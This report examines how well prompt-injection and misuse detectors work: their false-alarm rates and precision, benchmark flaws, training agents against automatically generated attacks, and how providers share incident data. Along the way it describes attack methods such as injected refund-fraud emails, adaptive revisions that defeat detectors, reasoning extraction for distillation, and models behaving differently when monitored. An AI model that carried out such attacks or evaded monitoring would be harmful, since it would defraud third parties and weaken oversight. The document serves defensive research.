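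Anthropic ran this system silently on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. This share includes any real attacks, so the false alarm rate can't be noticeably higher than 0.05% and may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the flags were correct. If the provider with 10 million requests a day used a detector like this, it would get about 5,000 flags a day. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 2% of the flags would be correct.

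The new design accounts for only part of the fall in false alarms from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The bigger gain was in efficiency, because the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power that one of those intermediate designs used.

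The newer design may also be harder to get past, though luck could explain the difference. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with those, so a low false alarm rate is easier to reach than it would be for fraudulent refund requests. A detector for refund fraud has to tell the thief apart from the customers who ask the shop for refunds all day.

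Evidence about injections in real traffic is less encouraging. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, used pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The study added other pages that matched suspicious text patterns, removed duplicates, and had three leading models vote twice on each remaining page. Only 58,036 of about 1.09 million pages received at least four of the six votes.

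Even if all 58,036 had come from the classifier's flags, at most about 11% of the pages it flagged would have contained a real injection, assuming the models voted correctly. A detector with that precision would flag at least eight harmless pages for every attack. This may be acceptable for a first stage that sends pages on for another check, but it would be a nuisance if the agent refused to read every flagged page.

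### Benchmarks with too many attacks

Chen and colleagues turned some of these pages into a benchmark. They kept each injection word for word and rewrote the page around it to remove private details. They also made a copy of each page without the injection, so a detector can't do well just by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

Half of the pages in the test are attacks, far more than any real service would see. The table shows how some of the detectors did when they read the pages as HTML, the code behind a web page. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that the researchers trained on other pages from the collection, and the rest are general models that received a description of prompt injection. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates. The last column applies the precision formula to a service where one page in 1,000 is an attack.

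| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision in the benchmark | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 87% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 95% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 59% | 0.1% |

A reported precision of 99% could mislead a customer, since 13 out of 14 alerts would be false if one page in 1,000 contained an attack. That rate is also high for the open web. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found there, about one in 1,700 of BrowseSafe-Guard's alerts would be real. The detector may raise fewer false alarms in everyday browsing, because the benchmark's harmless pages are copies of pages that contained injections and are probably harder than average to classify.

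False alarms also stop agents from finishing some tasks. When Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent that read pages as simplified text, the detector blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent completed 91% of ordinary tasks, down from 98%.

However, an agent's own model can't fully replace a separate detector. The researchers gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and separately asked them whether each page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it detected that injection when asked. Models are apparently less likely to detect attacks while doing another task.

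When a model is used to judge whether messages are attacks, its false alarm rate can depend heavily on its instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave a Llama model four versions of an instruction to look for attacks. With one version, the model caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless messages. With another, which told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. The second version also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

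Two detectors built specifically for prompt injection failed in opposite ways in Fomin's tests. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless messages, but it caught 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless messages, so a company reviewing its alerts would have to read most of its traffic.

### Attacks from an unfamiliar source

Researchers usually test a detector on examples they kept out of its training. But these often come from the same collections as the training examples, so the detector has trained on very similar messages. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this matters. He combined 18 public collections with about 105,000 messages, a little under half of them malicious. He then trained probes like Anthropic's, each on all but one of the collections, and tested each probe on the collection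 he had left out.

In an ordinary test by Fomin, a probe on one Llama model scored a random attack higher than a random harmless message 99.6% of the time. On collections not used to train it, the figure fell to 91.2%. The drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points across the four models for which Fomin ran both tests.

The probe did much worse on some collections than on average. One collection consists of ordinary business emails from Enron, an American energy company. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. At those rates, the shop's false alarms would rise from 80 a month to 1,740.

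Detection was just as uneven. The probe caught 71% of the emails from the LLMail-Inject contest when it had not trained on any of them. On a collection of attacks against agents, a probe on the Llama model caught 99% and a probe on a smaller Qwen model caught none, although both had looked nearly perfect in the ordinary test.

A likely reason is that the probes learned to recognise which collection a message came from. Six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only harmless messages, so identifying the collection is often enough to classify the message. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a message's collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five collections that contain both attacks and harmless messages. He tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved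 the results by only 0.7 points.

Similar problems are common in the wider field. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one methodological pitfall in each. In one experiment, leaking a fifth of the test data into a model's training raised its F1 score by about 0.1. F1 combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector's developers could accidentally cause a similar leak by putting rewordings of the same attack in both the training and test sets.

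Leaving a collection out of training doesn't necessarily leave out a type of attack, since two collections may contain the same types. According to Fomin, a detector called TaskTracker was trained without certain attack types but tested on messages from the same sources as its training data. Detectors tested on familiar sources commonly score above 99%. This suggests that a new type of attack in a familiar kind of message may be easier to catch than a known type in an unfamiliar kind of message, which would be a problem for a company that buys a detector trained on somebody else's emails.

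Cunningham and colleagues instead held out people, testing their probe on about 7,000 conversations from testers whose work they had never used for training. Attacks succeeded only about 1.4% of the time. This is an impressive result against new attackers, but they were all seeking weapons information, and some probably used tricks that other testers had already tried.

BrowseSafe++ can't show whether a detector would catch a new type of attack, because all 24 of its attack types appear in both the training and the test pages. It also provides little evidence about attacks in other languages, since English appears in about 89% of the injections. Because the researchers found the injections with a classifier and keyword patterns, an attack that neither recognised would be missing from the benchmark.

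The dates in Chen and colleagues' data are more useful, because a company could train a detector on injections that appeared before a chosen date and test it on later ones, which is close to the situation it would face in use. Chen and colleagues also labelled each injection's type, its place on the page and the attacker's goal. They had seen 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025 and 614 by 21 September 2026. Many of the new combinations rearrange familiar parts, so the increase doesn't mean that attackers invented 133 new methods.

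Published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. BrowseSafe-Guard stopped 95% of the original injections, but when attackers could revise each one up to 64 times, they succeeded in 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. The detector did slow them down, since after eight attempts they had succeeded in 60% of tasks instead of 79%. The delay helps if somebody is watching, because every blocked attempt can raise an alert.

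### Thousands of copies of the same trick

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that training on more attacks does not necessarily give better protection. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist injections rather than training a separate detector. They first ran two published programs that generate attacks automatically, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer hijacked the model in 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks. PISmith hijacked it in 69% and produced 7,132.

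The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both on 40 other tasks, using three kinds of hijacking attack that neither had seen. The most effective of the three worked in 11 tasks (27.5%) against the copy trained on 4,282 attacks and in 19 tasks (47.5%) against the copy trained on 7,132.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method. In reward training, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for finishing them without obeying the attack. In imitation training, it copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table also includes attacks from PIPETTE, their own program.

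| Model | Source of training attacks | Number of attacks | Tasks hijacked after reward training | Tasks hijacked after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
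| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collections gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons, but the two collections for Llama are almost the same size, and all but one of the differences are only one or two tasks. The exception is 19 tasks against 11, a gap of 20 percentage points. With so few tasks, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 40 points. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages would therefore probably be lower for ordinary tasks.

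He and colleagues think the larger collection did worse because it had too little variety. An attack generator earns a reward each time it succeeds, so once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by using it everywhere. Both older programs are also designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer could therefore score well on variety by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

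To measure variety in the tricks themselves, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked. They reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of basic tricks and had a model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE, which gives its generator an extra reward for tricks not yet on the list, reached about 0.6.

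PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer small collections and doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of size. Nobody has checked the model's grades against human judgement. Still, variety is the most plausible explanation for why a collection of 8,299 attacks helped when one of 7,132 did not.

Detectors that learn from examples could well have the same weakness. The shop's 1,500 artificial attack emails combined 20 aims, five languages and only 15 disguises. Translating them into five more languages would double the collection without adding a disguise, and one new disguise might help a detector more than all the translations.

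Some of the numbers in the table are low because the model gave up on more tasks, including ordinary ones. After imitation training on the two older collections, the Llama model completed only 15% to 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack, but it disrupts legitimate work, as a detector with too many false alarms does.

### Learning from a handful of examples

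A detector that misses a new attack might catch it a week later if its makers can update it from the first few examples. Training can take only minutes, as with Fomin's simplest probes, but Cisco's new classifiers take days or weeks to reach customers.

Testing a detector is the hard part when there are few examples. Suppose the shop discovers five emails that use a new trick. If it trains its detector on all five, catching them again proves very little, because the detector may have memorised them. If the detector then catches five out of five new ones, it could still be missing up to 45% of such emails, because a detector that catches only 55% would catch five in a row about one time in 20. The shop would learn more by asking a tester to write 60 new versions. If the detector caught them all, the shop could be fairly confident that the detector missed fewer than 5% of emails like those.

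An update can also create false alarms. If all five emails mention a replaced bank card, the detector may start flagging every customer whose bank has replaced a card. As with a new signature, the shop should test the update on old mail first.

### Where a detector is worth having

A small business can tolerate a fairly poor detector because it has few messages to check. The shop would do better still to run its detector only on the emails that lead to refunds. If it issues 800 refunds a month and ten of them result from attacks, the same detector would raise about nine true alerts and only eight false ones, compared with about 100 false alerts when it checks every email.

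A bank can justify checking many more false alarms. If an attack could send £50,000 to a thief and each check costs £1, checking every alert is worth the cost even when only one in 10,000 is real, as long as the bank has enough staff and can delay the payments.

A large provider can't have people read thousands of alerts a day for every kind of attack, so it has to let software respond. Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.05% seems low enough for automatic refusals when answering could help somebody make a weapon. Most detectors of injections in web pages have false alarm rates too high for this. An agent that stopped at 5% of harmless pages would interrupt about 64% of tasks that involve 20 pages (1 − 0.95²⁰). Instead, it could keep reading a flagged page but ask the user before sending anything or spending money.

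These figures don't establish whether detectors can catch attacks that are really new, and waiting for enough of them would take too long. If one email in 1,000 were an attack and a tenth of the attacks were new, researchers would need a million emails to collect 100 new attacks. A practical test would measure false alarms on real traffic and detection on attacks planted by hired testers.

Several companies could each freeze their detectors, including a classifier trained on catalogued attacks and an anomaly detector, on an agreed date and run them silently for three months. Testers would write 100 attacks based on tricks missing from the training data, and each tester could revise a failed attack a fixed number of times. Experts would read every alert and a random sample of the messages that raised none. With 100 attacks, the companies would know each detector's detection rate to within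 about ten percentage points. To show that a detector's false alarm rate was below 0.01%, they would need 30,000 harmless messages with no alerts.

The companies should agree in advance on what counts as success. The shop might require a detector that covers every email to catch at least 70 of the 100 attacks and raise no more than 100 false alarms a month. If the classifier passed, a catalogue would be worth paying for even though attackers keep inventing new tricks. If only the anomaly detector passed, the shop should spend the money on learning its own customers' habits. If each caught only 30 attacks, or caught 90 by flagging a fifth of the mail, the shop should put most of its budget into limiting what the assistant can do.

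## Whether the missing evidence exists but is not shared

Testers would have to plant the attacks in such a trial because no single company has enough confirmed real ones. But providers and deployers together hold records of a vast number of exchanges with language models, and some of those must be attacks. If they pooled their records, they might be able to build a baseline of malicious activity without waiting for new research.

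### Who holds which piece

Several organisations each hold part of the evidence about the email on order 5512.

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The email, the refund call, and similar emails to other customers | Whether the shop allows such refunds, and whether anyone complained |
| The shop | The order, both cards and any later complaint | The same email arriving at other shops |
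| The payment company | The refund and any dispute about it | The email that caused it |
| An outside researcher | Nothing, unless one of the others shares it | Everything above |

Suppose the thief sends the same email to 30 shops that use the same provider. Each shop sees one odd refund that looks like a mistake. The provider has 30 nearly identical emails, followed by 30 refunds, but doesn't know whether the shops approved the refunds. If three shops investigate complaints and tell the provider what they found, it can warn the other 27. Neither the provider nor any one shop could have worked this out alone, which is the best argument for pooling evidence.

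Providers miss some misuse because they lack this context. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps whose invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no exchange revealed that users were being deceived or charged.

Providers also see little of the results of misuse. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam in Indonesia that OpenAI investigated. The scammers wrote in messages that they made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify this, but the victims' banks might have been able to.

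### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what people who monitor AI systems find difficult about the work. NIST published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies.

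Participants said they lacked standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" The shop would have the same problem, because its thief exploited both the model's inability to separate instructions from data, which is the provider's concern, and a refund tool with too much power, which is the shop's.

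Rao and colleagues call the system for sharing information immature and say it has no central body to receive reports of flaws. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

Privacy limits what companies can share even when they want to. Their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally pass on without consent, and they may have promised confidentiality to business customers. Removing names isn't always enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions could still help someone identify its user.

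The section on security lists only one barrier of its own, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. It refers readers to an earlier section for problems with reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. Neither section estimates how often outsiders attack these systems. The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but they can't show whether sharing has improved since spring 2025.

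### Where reports go now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught abusing their models. Many of them used the models against third parties. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns that used fake journalists and a think tank.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* is more relevant to the shop because the campaign targeted the service itself. The operators manipulated conversations to extract the models' hidden reasoning, probably to train another model. OpenAI traced the campaign to the first week of July 2026 and published its account on 30 September, about 12 weeks later.

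Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from activity in Gemini, the group's own research and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts to copy models, but said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and often state-backed. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because these groups are good at avoiding detection.

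MITRE (2024) created a channel for incidents that companies don't want to publicise. Trusted contributors submit anonymised accounts of real incidents and receive other contributors' accounts in return. The format builds on STIX, a standard way for security software to exchange information about threats, and the project was meant to record the affected system, the attacker and how the victim detected the incident. The detection method would be especially useful because it could show how often companies learn of attacks from customers instead of from their own monitoring.

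More than 15 companies had worked with MITRE on the project by its launch in October 2024. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 20 new case studies in ATLAS and a faster process for investigating major incidents. They didn't say how many incidents companies had shared.

Public incident databases include the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria, so their totals can't simply be added together. They are also unlikely to contain many small thefts, because these rarely make the news.

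CVE entries cover flaws in products. In 2025, for example, Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have exploited, but neither source counts attacks. The CVE system also works best for software with numbered versions and a definite fix, so it is harder to write an entry for a jailbreak that works some of the time on several companies' models.

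The large providers can exchange information privately. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the members of this industry group signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can share details of flaws such as jailbreaks, information about attackers, and evidence of dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, including to improve their monitoring.

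The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the group plans to try sharing with other leading AI developers. The Forum is probably the easiest place to start building a baseline, because its members handle so much of the world's AI traffic. But companies like the shop aren't members, and the agreement deliberately focuses on the most serious risks, so a wave of small refund thefts might not qualify.

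In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called for a broader exchange, an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the centre to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026, a CISA official said that discussions were continuing and that he didn't know when the centre would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As its title suggests, IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* favours using the centres that other industries already have. In the meantime, companies can follow CISA's (2025) voluntary sharing procedures.

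Two newer American initiatives don't yet fill the gap. GOLD EAGLE, which the White House announced in July 2026, uses AI to find and fix software flaws in critical infrastructure, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It isn't a record of attacks on chatbots or agents. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Warner introduced the same month, aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents, but it is still a proposal.

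Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. The Act also sets a duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. That duty was due to start in August 2026 too, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems.

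The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The theft of £38 from a shop does not qualify. These reports should help regulators investigate serious incidents, but they will leave out nearly all failed attacks and most small successful ones.

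### What a provider's report leaves out

Anthropic's September 2026 report is one of the most detailed, and companies can act on parts of it immediately. For the dating network, it lists web domains, a server address and the names of phone apps, which other companies can look for in their own logs. It also describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The shop could check which of its vendors hold its key and replace the key regularly.

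In another case, an AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the tricks that worked in a much larger attack. Other providers could look for accounts that try many different tricks, then repeat a few of them thousands of times.

The report has less information about attacks on products like the shop's. It lists prompt injection against OpenClaw and LiteLLM, another program that people use with language models, among opportunistic criminals' methods, but gives no counts.

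Its largest numbers concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes unauthorised distillation to seven Chinese AI companies and gives totals for five of them. Each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
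| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare even within one report. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's.

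None of these figures is a base rate either, because Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges it examined in total. Alibaba's campaign would account for 1.5% of Claude's exchanges from May to July if there were 10 billion of them, but only 0.15% if there were 100 billion. The rate also depends on the unit, since the same campaign could count as one attacker, thousands of fraudulent accounts or 151 million exchanges.

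The report also can't include campaigns that Anthropic missed. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the misuse it found is probably more ordinary than the report suggests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as the origins of its leads. Publishing the number of cases from each source would be a simple improvement. If half came from outsiders, for example, readers would know that Anthropic's own monitoring often missed attacks.

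Anthropic (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025 it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many of the accounts belonged to attackers. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but most banned users never appealed, so the share of mistaken bans is also unknown.

The 832 accounts that Anthropic compared with ATT&CK are a tiny part of this total, about one in 1,700 of a year's bans if the company kept banning accounts at the same pace. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the apparent rise in dangerous users.

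### Reasons for keeping records private

Customer privacy is a good reason not to pool the text of conversations. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, and one of those customers had entered live passwords belonging to several large companies. An archive of millions of such conversations would be an attractive target for thieves.

Companies can share counts with much less risk. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, matched 13,873 actions to ATT&CK categories and published the results without identifying anyone. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. Small counts can still reveal identities, because a report of one attack on a shoe shop in Leeds might be enough to identify the shop. An exchange could avoid this by publishing a category only when at least ten companies had reported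 something in it.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors, and that joining a voluntary exchange shouldn't trigger a duty to report to the government. It would leave many near misses to voluntary sharing, because too many minor reports could hide serious ones. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to file compulsory reports, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow. A purely voluntary system also lets companies withhold whatever would embarrass them most.

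Concern about reputation also discourages honest reporting. If the shop announces 12 thefts, it will look less safe than a competitor that never checked. Publishing only combined totals would solve this problem, but someone trustworthy would still need to know which company sent each report. Otherwise, a single theft reported by the shop, the provider and the payment company could be counted three times.

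The fear of helping attackers is justified when reports contain exact methods. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. It also describes a criminal who had apparently collected bug reports from bounty programmes to prepare attacks on particular companies. An exchange should therefore share new signatures privately with defenders before releasing them more widely. But attackers would gain very little from total counts, such as a report that 200 shops had confirmed 90 attacks last month.

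The shop could contribute to such a total without sharing any customer's words. Its monthly return might look like this:

| Figure | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the assistant read | 10,000 | Turns counts into rates |
| Emails staff read at random, and attacks among them | 300 and 0 | Helps estimate what the detector missed |
| Alerts staff checked, and attacks among them | 60 and 9 | Gives the detector's precision |
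| Attacks that led to a refund | 2 | Separates attempts from successes |
| Attacks first reported by a customer | 1 | Shows that monitoring missed something |

The return should also state the definition of an attack, the model version and whether the shop keeps the text of emails. Many small companies would find this tedious, and those that volunteered would probably have better security than the rest. The exchange would also need to recruit some less careful shops, perhaps by offering them free monitoring.

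### Attacks that nobody noticed

Pooling incident reports can't reveal an attack that none of the companies noticed. Suppose 100 companies each receive ten attacks a month and detect four. Together they will report 400 attacks out of 1,000. If another 100 similar companies join, the total will rise to 800 out of 2,000, but the companies will still be missing 60% of the attacks without knowing it.

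Sharing the details would help shops find some of the attacks they missed. If one shop circulated the card number and wording a thief had used through a protected channel, the others could search their old records for them. The original 100 shops might find 250 of the 600 attacks they had missed, but they would still miss the other 350 if those had nothing in common with the known cases. Shops that had kept OpenTelemetry's defaults couldn't search for the wording, though they could look for the card in their payment records.

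To find attacks unlike any they had seen before, the shops would have to read some emails that nothing had flagged. If 30 shops split the 1,000 hours it takes to read 30,000 emails, each would spend about 33 hours reading 1,000 of its own. To pool the results, they would only have to share how many emails they had read and how many attacks they had found, not the emails themselves. They would first have to agree on what counts as an attack, including whether a customer's polite request for a refund she doesn't deserve is one.
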